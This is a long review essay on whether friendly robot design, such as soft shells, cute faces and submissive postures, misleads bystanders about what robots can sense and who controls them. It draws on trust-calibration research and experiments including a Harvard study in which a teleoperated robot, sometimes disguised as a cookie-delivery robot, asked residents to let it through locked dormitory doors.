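# Friendly robot design and public vigilance about what robots can do

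## What friendly robot design is and how it could mislead

Cobalt, a security robot that patrols offices, carries more than 60 sensors and connects to a remote human specialist. A fabric skirt covers its drive mechanism, sensors and cameras. According to Cobalt Robotics' *Design matters* (2018), the cloth improves airflow and makes the robot look soft and friendly. Many other robots that watch, patrol or could carry weapons come with soft shells, pet names, faces or dance routines. Such presentation could lead people to misjudge what a robot can do, who controls it and how closely someone should oversee it. It could also make some people's beliefs more accurate, because those who know robots mainly from films may fear a bare machine more than they should, and a gentler shell might reduce that fear.

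### Four judgments about a robot

Friendly design means choices of shape, material, face, movement, name or publicity intended to make a robot seem likeable or harmless. The definition depends on what designers and marketers intend, so a robot can have a friendly design and still frighten people. Because publicity is included, a video of a robot dancing counts as friendly design even if the robot's appearance hasn't changed.

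Someone who meets a robot in a corridor forms several judgments about it, and friendly design could change one without changing the others. One judgment is about capability, meaning what the robot can sense, record, send, decide and physically do, including anything its operator can do through it. Another is about purpose, such as whether the robot is there to guide visitors or to gather evidence about them.

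People also form some idea of who controls a robot, but they have little evidence to base it on. Many robots work at least partly by teleoperation, meaning that a person controls them from a distance, often out of sight. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, the roboticist describes driverless cars that blocked intersections in San Francisco and Austin while drivers, pedestrians and police could only wait for a remote operator at the company to notice.

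The remaining judgment is how likely the robot is to cause harm. Perceived threat is how dangerous a person feels a robot to be, whatever it can really do. Softness is a poor guide to the real danger. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot that looks soft may still hit hard if it moves fast or has a lot of mass behind the blow.

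Some evidence suggests that a design can improve one of these judgments while worsening another. In *Informing robot design through early public engagement*, members of the public considered socially assistive robots, which help people partly through company and conversation. They saw rigid versions as more intimidating, but soft versions made them worry about emotional dependence and whether the robot was trustworthy. A single score for "acceptance" would have hidden most of these differences.

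A person who meets a robot in a corridor is often a bystander, someone who has not bought the robot, hired it or agreed to its presence. Bystanders can be vigilant by paying attention, asking questions and taking precautions. Institutions can be vigilant too. For instance, before a city council pays for a police robot, it can ask what the robot records.

### Cuteness, liking and judged risk

One reason to expect friendly design to affect people is the baby schema, a set of infant-like features that people tend to find cute and want to care for. The concept comes from the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, recovered the original list from his German text. It includes a large head with a domed forehead, large low-set eyes, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and elastic surface and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added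 clumsy movement. Most research since then has studied only faces, but the other features matter for robots because a patrol robot without a face can still have a rounded body and a soft covering.

Kawaguchi and Waller also say that researchers use the term "baby schema" inconsistently. Some mean any picture of an infant, while others mean a scale of features on which an adult face can score high. Only the scale is useful for robots. The features also don't work one at a time. Several of the studies in their review found that eye size alone correlates poorly with cuteness, so giving a security robot large eyes is not guaranteed to produce the intended response. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* distinguishes infant-like features, which belong to the object, from perceived cuteness, which is the feeling they produce in the viewer.

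That feeling seems to extend to machines. In *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) had 156 people rate the 251 robots in a public database for cuteness and for the emotions they evoked. A separate group of 152 rated how much the robots made them want to take care of them. Cuter robots drew more positive emotion, less negative emotion and a stronger wish to care, and the emotions accounted for part of the link between cuteness and care. These are correlations between online ratings. Wanting to look after a robot also differs from holding a belief about what it records, and the earlier experiments that Perugia and colleagues review had conflicting results on whether infant-like features make a robot seem more trustworthy.

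A second idea, the affect heuristic, would connect the feeling to a judgment of danger. Weighing risks takes effort, so people rely on how much they like or dislike something instead, and they judge things they like to be low in risk and high in benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this by asking 54 psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and cellular phones, and giving about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. If people use liking as a shortcut, the inverse relationship between the two ratings should be stronger under time pressure. The average correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was indeed −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. In a second study, people received information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology,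 and their rating of the other quality tended to move in the opposite direction.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Text that praised the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives lowered the judged risk by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Text that played down the benefits did not raise judged risk, although the theory predicted it would. Efendic and colleagues caution that their result shows that information about benefits changes judgments of risk, but people might infer risk from benefits by reasoning, without relying on feeling.

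The affect heuristic is a plausible explanation for how friendly design could mislead people about robots, but the effect may be modest. Both experiments changed people's judgments through text or time pressure, not through an object's appearance. They also asked about whole technologies, whereas someone standing beside a particular robot can also judge it by its size and what it is doing.

### What a robot's appearance promises

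Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Packbot military robot, considers a robot's appearance from the seller's point of view. According to his first law, a robot's appearance is a promise about its abilities and intelligence, and people will accept the robot only if it meets or slightly exceeds that promise. A Roomba is a flat disk with a handle, so people can correctly guess from its appearance that it can clean a floor and be picked up but cannot climb stairs. The Packbot has tracks like a small tank, which make it look able to climb stairs, and after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 Packbots drove up rubble-covered stairs inside the wrecked reactor buildings.

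Brooks warns against robots that look more capable than they are. A soft-looking security robot raises the opposite worry, that it looks less capable than it is. Only the first fault loses the manufacturer sales, because a customer whose robot cannot do what its body suggested is disappointed and does not buy another. Sales do not suffer when a visitor never learns that a robot had a thermal camera, since the visitor has nothing to be disappointed about and is not the customer.

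### How to tell whether people have misjudged a robot

The standard terms for such mismatches come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It then distinguished three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a machine.

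*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. As an example of low resolution, Pagliarani and colleagues describe a user who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time.

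*Specificity* is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the machine and a particular moment. Functional specificity is low when someone sees a robot steer neatly around people and concludes that it must also handle their images with care. Temporal specificity is low when their trust stays the same as the situation changes, for example when a remote operator takes over from the software.

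These ideas need some adjustment for bystanders. Lee and See wrote about people who depend on a machine to do something for them, and they say that trust is not involved otherwise. A passer-by usually wants nothing from a patrol robot. So calibration here means, more broadly, how well people's beliefs about a robot match the facts, and overtrust means relying on a robot, or letting it in, more readily than the evidence warrants. A pilot who overtrusts an autopilot overestimates what it can do, but people can also overtrust a robot by underestimating it, as when an office worker talks freely beside one because it seems to have no microphone.

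Pagliarani and colleagues propose a way to measure this, which they call perceptual alignment. Researchers ask people to estimate limits of the robot that matter for the encounter, such as its sensing range, its success rate or how much contact it tolerates, and subtract the measured values. The resulting gap is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. Suppose tests put a robot's sensing range at 10 metres. A person who guesses 3 metres has a gap of −7, and one who guesses 17 has a gap of +7. The average gap is zero even though both guesses are far off, which is one good reason to report overestimates and underestimates separately, as Pagliarani and colleagues say researchers should. Their own reason is that the two errors have different consequences and need different remedies.

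They regard overestimates as the more serious error because, in physical interaction, overestimating a robot's abilities can lead to unexpected contact, while underestimating them only leaves a useful ability unused. That ranking suits a robot arm that hands a patient a cup of water, but not a robot that watches people, because people can lose their privacy to an ability they don't suspect the robot has.

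### Two shells for one patrol robot

An invented example shows how the scoring works. Researchers list ten functions that a patrol robot might have. Their robot has six: it drives itself, records video, records sound, senses heat, reads identity badges and lets a remote guard watch and speak. It cannot recognise faces, read nearby phones, grab a person or fire a weapon. One group of people sees the robot in a plain metal shell, and another sees the same hardware in a friendly shell. Everyone ticks the functions they think the robot has and rates their trust in it from 1 to 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, all members of a group give the same answers. The table compares the plain group's result with two results that the friendly shell might produce.

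| Invented result | Real functions missed (of 6) | Absent functions imagined (of 4) | Total errors | Net gap (functions ticked minus functions present) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 1 | 3 | 4 | +2 | 3 |
| Friendly shell, fear corrected | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Friendly shell, sensors overlooked | 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 5 |

People who see the plain robot think it can recognise faces, grab people and shoot. If the friendly shell corrects this fear, people still believe the robot can recognise faces but no longer think it can grab or shoot, and they still notice five of its six real functions. If the shell leads people to overlook the sensors, they stop imagining a weapon but also fail to suspect the microphone, the heat sensor, the badge reader and the remote guard. Trust rises from 3 to 5 in both cases, so a study that measured only trust could not distinguish them. Higher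 trust alone is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The friendly shell may well make people's beliefs more accurate where they fear the plain robot too much.

People who see the plain shell tick 83% of the real functions and 75% of the absent ones, a difference of 8 percentage points. When the friendly shell leads people to overlook the sensors, they tick 33% and 25%, which is also a difference of 8 points. They are no worse than the plain group at telling real functions from absent ones, but they answer "no" more often. When the friendly shell corrects people's fear, the difference grows to 58 points, and this is the only case in which they have learned anything about the robot.

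Real studies would have to settle some matters that the example skips. A simple count treats imagining a weapon and missing a microphone as equal errors, which few people would accept. The list also deals mostly with what the robot can do. Beliefs about its purpose would have to be checked against the operator's contract or written policy, and beliefs about its danger against a record of injuries and incidents. Studies also need the plain version for comparison. A metal case can hide a microphone as well as cloth can, so ignorance of a sensor counts against friendly design only if people who saw the same robot in a plain shell knew more.

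### From design to oversight

The argument that friendly design undermines vigilance has four steps. Design changes how people feel about a robot, the feeling changes what they believe about it, the belief changes how they behave, and the changed behaviour weakens oversight. Each step could be true or false independently of the others.

The link from design to feeling has the best support so far, from research on baby schema. The link from feeling to belief rests on the affect heuristic, and theorists disagree about which comes first. Finucane and colleagues put feeling before the judgment of risk. Lee and See follow a psychological model in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, although they allow that feeling also shapes trust. If belief comes first, a clear statement of what the robot records might be enough to undo the effect of a soft shell, but if feeling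 comes first, people could read the statement and still feel and act as before.

People do not always act on what they believe about a robot, either. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a plainly malfunctioning home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, yet still did what it asked, including things that they could not undo or that touched on someone's privacy. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want researchers to record what people think and what they do in the same sessions, including how often they intervene, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull back from it. A bystander's behaviour might include asking who is watching through the camera, or refusing to hold a door open.

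The link from behaviour to oversight is the least direct, because institutions do most of the oversight. Passers-by who like a robot may complain less, and a city council that hears no complaints may ask fewer questions. But a council can also demand a list of sensors from the vendor, even if its members like the robot. Laboratory experiments can isolate the early links by changing only the robot's look. Studying the later links requires cases from outside the laboratory, such as security robots, police and military robot dogs, delivery robots and home robots, where people had something to lose and someone had to decide how closely to watch the robot.

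## Laboratory experiments on cute and unthreatening robots

Laboratory experiments have tested the early steps of the argument, that a robot's design affects people's feelings and that those feelings affect their beliefs. They show that appearance changes how people feel about a robot and how much they say they trust it. But the effects are often modest, people's behaviour does not always match their ratings, and mistakes that people notice can undo trust within a single session. None of the experiments in this section asked people what a robot could sense or record and then checked their answers against the facts.

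### Cute faces

In their surveys of 251 robots, Perugia and colleagues found that a robot's average cuteness rating correlated very strongly with the positive emotion the robot evoked (0.94, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship), with negative emotion (−0.77) and with people's wish to take care of it (0.77). Robots that looked younger also seemed cuter, as the baby schema would predict. Having a face was much more weakly related to cuteness (0.24), and having eyes had no statistically significant relationship with it.

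The raters behind these averages disagreed a lot. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, cuteness ratings scored only about 0.23 for individual raters, but 0.90 when averaged over a whole group. A designer could therefore predict a group's average response to a robot fairly well, but not how a particular person will respond.

The scale for negative emotion combined ratings of how alert, distressed, disturbed and irritated each robot made people feel. Alertness is close to vigilance, and a person can be alert without being upset. Cuter robots scored lower on the combined scale, which could mean that people were less on their guard or only that they found the robots less unpleasant. Testing whether cuteness reduces vigilance would require separating the alertness rating from the other three.

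The surveys test only whether a robot's design affects how people feel about it. They also used still pictures, which give little idea of a robot's size, and cute robots differ from other robots in other ways too. Experiments that alter the infant-like features themselves avoid this last problem, and Perugia and colleagues describe several. Berque and colleagues found that people judged virtual robots with baby-schema features less intimidating and more approachable, but no more trustworthy. Chen and Jia, and separately Song and colleagues, however, found that people rated robots with infant-like faces as more trustworthy. Guo and colleagues found that cuteness made customers more willing to interact with a robot that offered entertainment or friendly conversation, but made no difference for financial advice or car repairs. If that result extends to security work, a cute patrol robot may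 benefit less from its looks than a cute toy does.

Most of those experiments used pictures or virtual robots. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*, used a Furhat, a physical robot head that projects a digital face onto a translucent mask from behind. Each of 32 people at the University of Sheffield sat opposite it and judged eight faces, which combined small or large eyes, narrow or round eyes, and thin or thick eyebrows. They used a seven-point scale to rate each face on five statements, such as "The robot is deceptive" and "I can trust the robot". They also played a trust game, in which a player gives some tokens to a partner, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to give back.

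Round-eyed faces averaged 4.31 for trustworthiness and narrow-eyed faces 3.75, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Round-eyed faces also did better in the trust game. Large eyes had no overall advantage, although Barrow and Moore had expected one. The effect of eye size on the average ratings depended on eye shape.

| Eye shape | Small eyes | Large eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 4.47 | 4.15 |
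| Narrow | 3.56 | 3.94 |

In interviews, people called the large eyes "very intense" or "alien in appearance", and Barrow and Moore think they may have stretched the face too far. The small narrow eyes were barely visible, which could explain why people trusted those faces least. The experiment therefore does not rule out that large eyes on a well-designed face would increase trust. As with cuteness, though, eye size alone predicted people's responses poorly.

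All eight faces belonged to the same machine, and players never learned how many tokens any of them returned. Eye shape therefore gave people no information about how the robot would behave, yet it changed their ratings and investments. This is evidence that appearance can influence trust even when capability is the same. It doesn't show whether people trusted the round-eyed faces too much or the narrow-eyed ones too little.

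### Robots designed to disturb people

If friendly features reassure people, the opposite features should unsettle them. In *It Almost Wanted to Hurt Someone*, Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waikato in New Zealand used existing research to build a robot called Spike that was as creepy as possible. It was a dark blue hexagonal column about 93 centimetres tall, with spikes on its head, a mechanical mouth and small pupils in large eyes. It moved in jerks and zigzags, and its eyes twitched at random intervals.

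Spike roamed around a pen while 104 people watched it and did design activities. They then rated it on a standard questionnaire. Their average score for disturbance was 3.4 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint of 4, and individual scores ranged from 1 to 7. When each person described the robot in three words, "angry" appeared 28 times, "scary" 18 times, "cool" 16 times and "creepy" only 6 times. Their written comments were more negative than their scores. Of the comments, 45.5% were negative, 9.9% were positive, and most of the rest were mixed.

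The experiment had no friendlier version of Spike for comparison, so it could not measure the size of the effect of the spikes or the twitching. Most participants were between 16 and 19, and a robot in a pen at a university workshop may worry people less than the same robot in a car park. Still, the range of responses suggests that designers have less control over how threatening a robot seems than the lists of creepy features imply, and the effect of a friendly shell may vary as much.

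Another difficulty with such ratings is that they can depend on what a robot's maker says about it. In *Applying the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to Social Robots*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Turner, Bowen and colleagues scored six commercial robots themselves, using each robot's photo, web page and advertising video. None was rated creepy overall. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, scored highest, partly because the five evaluators were unsure where its data went. AV1, which attends school on behalf of children who cannot, scored lower, partly because its maker emphasised privacy.

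Those scores are weak evidence about the public because there were only five evaluators, all of them the paper's own authors. But the exercise suggests that learning about a robot's data can change how people feel about it, so beliefs and feelings may influence each other. Turner and colleagues also concluded that a robot can seem harmless at first but have unethical practices that the scale does not capture well. Several of the scale's questions are about whether a device looks bizarre or would be embarrassing in public, and none is about what the device records.

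### Human likeness, ability and threat

Learning what a robot can do may alarm people more when the robot looks human. In *The interactive effects of robot anthropomorphism and robot ability on perceived threat and support for robotics research*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed people a video of either an android, which closely resembles a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human form but is obviously a machine. Some participants also heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks, while others heard nothing about how robots compared with humans.

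Among people who were not given the information about ability, perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two robots. Among those who were, people who saw the android felt significantly more threatened than people who saw the humanoid, and they gave less support to robotics research. The effect of a robot's appearance depended on what people believed about its ability, which statisticians call an interaction, so the two need to be assessed together.

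Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured two kinds of threat that help to explain the result. Realistic threat concerns jobs, safety and resources, while identity threat is the sense that something undermines what makes humans distinctive. A robot that looks like a machine can be much stronger or faster than a person without raising questions about human uniqueness, since cranes and calculators already are. An android with the same abilities looks more like a replacement for a person, both at work and in general. Greater ability can therefore raise perceived threat much more when a robot looks human than when it looks like a machine.

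The researchers gave participants a belief about what the robot could do and then measured how threatened they felt, so the experiment tests whether such beliefs affect feelings of threat. The alleged abilities were well beyond those of any real android in 2016, so some of the fear rested on exaggeration. Few patrol robots look human, and people may react more calmly to learning that a rounded, faceless machine can recognise them than to learning that an android can, though the experiment did not test this.

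Androids may also cause unease because they look almost human. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley hypothesis, which holds that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost but not quite human and suddenly seem eerie. A realistic face meant to look friendly could therefore seem eerie instead. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of whether this eeriness reduces trust in robots, virtual characters and other artificial agents.

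Of those studies, 41 tested the relationship. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, and 10 reported no effect. These add up to 51 because Alipour and colleagues counted 10 studies in two categories. In one of the stronger studies, by Mathur and Reichling, people looked at pictures of robot faces and decided how much of a virtual 100 dollars to entrust to each. They entrusted less to the faces that fell into the uncanny valley.

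Context and age both affected the dip in trust. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five humanoid robots and described each as either a tutor or a hotel clerk. Trust dipped in both roles, but less for the tutor. Tu and colleagues found the dip among young and middle-aged adults, while people aged 60 to 87 trusted robots more the more human they looked.

None of the 53 studies measured trust through people's actions during a real interaction with an agent. In 42 of them, people only saw pictures, videos or transcripts, and 46 measured trust or something related to it only through self-reports. This is a large gap because what people report can differ from what they do. Alipour and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted a more human-like adviser more, but whether they followed the advice depended mainly on its quality.

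An eerie face is not a reliable warning either. If people distrust a robot because its skin looks slightly wrong, their distrust is unrelated to its sensors or safety record, and a less eerie design might make their trust more accurate. But if an eerie robot really does record everything, their unease would put them on guard, though for the wrong reason.

### A robot dog that crouches

Posture can make a robot less intimidating even if it has no face. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, can carry an arm that extends above its body like a neck. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) programmed a "dominant" version that trotted with its legs extended and its arm raised, and a "submissive" version that crawled with bent legs and a retracted arm.

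Twenty-one people at Delft University of Technology met the robot 32 times each. In half of the trials they walked towards it along a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and in the other half their path crossed the robot's at an intersection. Hashimoto and colleagues recorded the positions of the robot and the participants with motion trackers, and asked the participants to rate on a five-point scale how safe they had felt.

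People gave the submissive robot an average of 3.5 and the dominant one 3.2. The difference was statistically reliable but small, the same size as the difference between crossing the robot's path and meeting it head-on. In their comments, 11 of the 21 people had a more negative impression of the dominant version, which they called intimidating, scary or arrogant. One person had the reverse reaction, because the submissive robot's crouch reminded them of an animal stalking its prey and about to pounce.

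The change in posture had no detectable effect on how people walked. In the corridor, they kept about the same distance from both versions (p = 0.5), with weak evidence of a difference in how long they took to reach the closest point (p = 0.07). At the intersection, people reached the crossing point before the robot in 81.5% of trials, and the robot's posture made no clear difference to how often this happened.

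This is one of the few results that bear on whether feelings about a robot change behaviour. People felt a little safer but took the same precautions. Both versions had the same maximum speed of half a metre per second and the same half-metre margin around obstacles, so treating them alike was sensible. However, the corridor left people little room to vary their path, and the researchers had told them not to collide with the robot. With 21 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small change in behaviour. Keeping clear of a moving machine is also only one kind of vigilance, and a person could give Spot plenty of space without ever wondering where its video goes.

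Hashimoto and colleagues predicted that people who had already met Spot in person would feel safer. Those 11 people gave an average safety rating of 3.3, while the 10 who knew it only from photos and videos gave 3.5. Some participants said the robot worried them more when they saw it stumble or stop inconsistently. The groups were small and had formed by chance, so the difference may reflect something else about their members, but it is consistent with the idea that videos leave out awkward moments that people see in live encounters. The experiment did not compare feelings of safety with accident records, so it does not show which group had the more accurate view.

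### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Most of these experiments measured first impressions. In a more recent one, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), 50 men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. The experiment lasted about two and a half hours, long enough for the men to gain some trust in the robot and then lose it.

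In the experiment reported in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, half of the men met a Pepper robot that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while it listened. For the other half, the robot spoke the same words but stayed motionless. In each of three rounds, the men chatted with the robot and then did two tasks. In one, they chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and the robot then argued for a different one. In the other, they ranked five paintings and could reorder them after hearing the robot's critique. The researchers counted how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. They also measured trust by questionnaire, recorded activity at the front of the brain with a head-worn sensor, and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva samples.

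Pepper behaved well for two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply whether the robot was expressive or motionless. A pleasant manner did not prevent these drops. The men's response was reasonable because the robot had become less reliable.

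The effect of the expressive manner is less clear. Topoglu and colleagues write that it can make a robot's errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". But in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, who are members of the same team, explain that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that the main difference was in people's brain responses. When the expressive robot made mistakes, activity rose in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Men with more oxytocin at that point also trusted the robot less and took less of its advice.

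Oxytocin has a reputation as a bonding hormone, so the team did not expect it to rise as trust fell. They interpret the rise as a sign of vigilance towards a partner who breaks social rules. That interpretation depends partly on exploratory analyses, and the errors came at the end of a long session, when people may have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses, including a version with the order varied, gave small but consistent support. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that friendliness makes the loss worse.

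The experiment also helps to fill the gap that Alipour and colleagues identified, since it recorded what people did during a real conversation with a robot. But that robot interrupted and talked nonsense, which anyone can notice. A security robot whose microphone works perfectly gives the people around it no such signal, so they could go on liking it for years without learning anything that would make them more careful. The fragile trust in this experiment is therefore reassuring about incompetent robots, but it is little evidence about competent robots that people misunderstand.

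### Comparing judgments with the facts

One small pilot study comes closest to checking people's judgments against a known truth. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked whether people are too generous when they train a cute robot. Some robots learn from human feedback by repeating whatever people approve of, so praise for bad work can teach them bad habits. Earlier researchers had found that people tend to give more praise than criticism. In one experiment with a program learning Tetris, 17% of participants kept giving it positive feedback even though it played terribly.

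Eggers and colleagues attached a tablet to a robot with a mechanical arm. The tablet showed either a cute face, with larger eyes placed lower down, or a plainer one with smaller eyes near the top. Fourteen people saw both and, as intended, rated the cute face higher for cuteness (4.0 out of 5, against 2.79). For each face, they then watched four recordings of the arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. Two were successes and two were clear failures. Participants pressed a key for praise or criticism as often as they liked.

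On average, people gave 2.65 times as much praise as criticism to the robot with the cute face, and 1.71 times as much to the one with the plainer face. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061, one-sided test), and with 14 people it could easily be chance. The recordings also varied from one set to the next. If the result holds up in a larger study, it would mean that a cute face makes people judge the same mix of good and bad work more leniently. Researchers would still need to count praise for failures separately, because extra praise for successes would not reduce accuracy.

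Being lenient about a robot's performance is very different from being unaware of its sensors. Two of the experiments above could have tested what people believed about the robot itself by adding a question or two.

In the Delft experiment, one participant inferred from Spot's crouch that it was more cautious, and wrote, "I assume it will detect me on time." The robot's obstacle margin was the same in both postures. Others felt that the dominant version was looking them in the eye, but Hashimoto and colleagues point out that its apparent face was the hand at the end of its arm. These participants based their beliefs about the robot's abilities on its posture and shape, but their scattered comments can't show how common such errors were or whether one posture produced more of them.

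In the Pepper experiment, a hidden human operator controlled the robot throughout, following a script. Researchers who repeat it could ask participants at the end who they thought was choosing the robot's words, and see whether the nods and gestures made them less likely to suspect a person.

Perugia and colleagues have called for studies of whether cuteness can deceive people, and of how it affects their reactions when a robot leaks data or someone misuses it. It is hard to make such a leak feel real in a laboratory, because volunteers can assume that the researchers have checked the robot and will keep their recordings safe. It is also hard to recreate a stranger's decision, made alone, about whether to let a robot through a locked door.

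## The robot that asked to be let into a Harvard dormitory

In March 2016, a knee-high robot on wheels stood beside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and asked people returning in the evening to let it in. Serena Booth, a computer science student, controlled it from out of sight and watched through its camera. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues counted how many people helped. Piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secure door with that person's consent.

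The residents had good reasons to refuse. The doors opened only with a card, and a sign at each one discouraged piggybacking. Less than a week before the experiment, an email had warned students about thieves who got in this way. Harvard had also received several bomb threats in the previous four years.

### The experiment

The robot was a Turtlebot, a simple machine with no face. When someone approached, it said in a synthesised male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If they kept walking, it added, "Please!" It could answer questions with "Yes", "No" or "My name is Gaia", or repeat its request. The door closed too fast for the robot to follow anyone in, so it got in only if someone held the door or pressed the wheelchair button. Afterwards the researchers explained the experiment and asked for a short interview, sometimes running after people who had avoided the door.

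The researchers tried three versions. In one, the plain robot asked to come in, and in another it stood inside and asked to go out. In the third, it appeared to work for Robot Grub, a food-delivery company they had invented. A clear box on its top showed the company's web address and held cookies from a shop students knew. The robot also added, "I am making a delivery."

The experiment involved 108 people, 47 of them alone and the other 61 in 25 groups. Each lone person or group counted as one trial, which made 72 trials.

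| Version | Lone people who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Cookie robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Sixteen lone people let the cookie robot in and 5 did not, so the odds of entry were 16 to 5, or 3.2. For the plain robot they were 3 to 13, or 0.23. The ratio of these odds is about 14. Booth and colleagues report a lower odds ratio, 6.7, because they estimated one effect for lone people and groups combined, and the disguise made little difference to groups.

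The disguise very probably worked, since chance alone would produce such a large gap between lone people's responses less than once in a thousand experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 3 to about 70, so the disguise may have tripled the odds or multiplied them many times over. If two more people had held the door for the plain robot, the estimated ratio would have been 7.

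The comparison between entering and leaving is weaker still. Booth and colleagues expected people to help the robot leave more readily than enter, because only entry threatens security. Lone people did help it leave about twice as often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people were "as likely" to do one as the other. The sample was too small to support that conclusion. With only 26 lone people across the two versions, the odds of helping the robot leave could plausibly have been anywhere from half to 17 times the odds of letting it in. It therefore remains unclear whether people treated the locked door as a reason for caution.

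Groups were much more willing than people on their own to let the plain robot in. Booth and colleagues suggest that members of a group felt reassured by one another and kept their doubts to themselves. But the researchers could not assign people to groups, and friends coming home together may have been in a more playful mood than someone alone at night.

### People who thought it might be a bomb

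In 15 of the 72 trials, someone said that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it anyway in 13 of those 15 (7 of 8 lone people and 6 of 7 groups). They helped in 29 of the other 57 trials (51%). It would be odd if fear of a bomb made people more helpful, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078).

The interviews may have exaggerated the difference in helping between people who mentioned a bomb and those who did not. In 18 trials people declined to be interviewed, so they had less opportunity to mention one. If many of them had also walked past the robot, they would have lowered the rate of helping among people who did not mention a bomb. The questions may also have affected the result. According to the paper's methods section, the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked those who had refused only why they refused, though the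 results section suggests that everyone was asked both questions. *In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, makes the more modest claim that people who felt threatened were just as likely to help as anyone else.

A more serious difficulty is that Booth and colleagues do not separate people who mentioned a bomb while they were with the robot from those who mentioned one only in the interview. Someone who first thought of a bomb when a researcher asked about concerns had no chance to act on the thought. A repeat of the experiment could count only remarks that people made before they reached the door.

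The experiment's most important result is that at least some people seem to have suspected the robot was carrying a bomb and still let it in. Making risks more obvious would be the natural remedy if friendly design weakened vigilance by keeping people from noticing them, but it might not have changed what these people did. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, which hardly describes someone who suspects a bomb.

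Booth and colleagues suggest that residents may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had staff and a security guard. Residents may also have felt that refusing would be rude, as it would be with a person. Another possibility is that people thought a bomb was possible but very unlikely, although the researchers say these people did not seem to be joking.

A few people took precautions. One ran to the guard, who knew about the experiment and let the person and the robot in. Another backed away and used a different door about 20 metres off. Only one of the 108 people asked whether the robot had a card to open the door. The robot repeated its request, and that person's group let it in. Another participant admitted that she had helped only because she wanted a video for Snapchat.

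### A job, a treat or a friendly look

The cookie version combined a company name, a box of food and an extra sentence, but it did not have a cute face. The experiment cannot show which of the three additions mattered. The interviews suggest that the robot's apparent job mattered. Many people who met the plain robot outside said they did not know what it was for. Nobody gave that reason for their response to the cookie robot, which almost everyone thought was delivering cookies.

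The disguise did not make people more trusting of autonomous systems in general. Lone people at the entrance rated their trust in such systems at 3.10 out of 5 if they met the plain robot and 3.06 if they met the cookie robot, but they let the cookie robot in four times as often. A study that relied on this rating would have missed the effect, although a question about the particular robot might have detected it.

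The interviews also allow a rare comparison between what people believed about a robot and the facts. Of the 87 people whose answers the researchers report, 49 thought the robot was acting autonomously, but Booth was controlling it. Some of the 38 who said it was not autonomous may also have been mistaken, because one group gave that answer but believed that "a really smart program" was in control. At least half therefore did not realise that a person was watching them. People who thought the robot was remote-controlled were more likely to speak to it (23 of 38, against 16 of 49), but not more likely to help it by a statistically significant margin. Booth and colleagues do not break these beliefs down by version, so it is unclear whether the cookies made the mistake more common.

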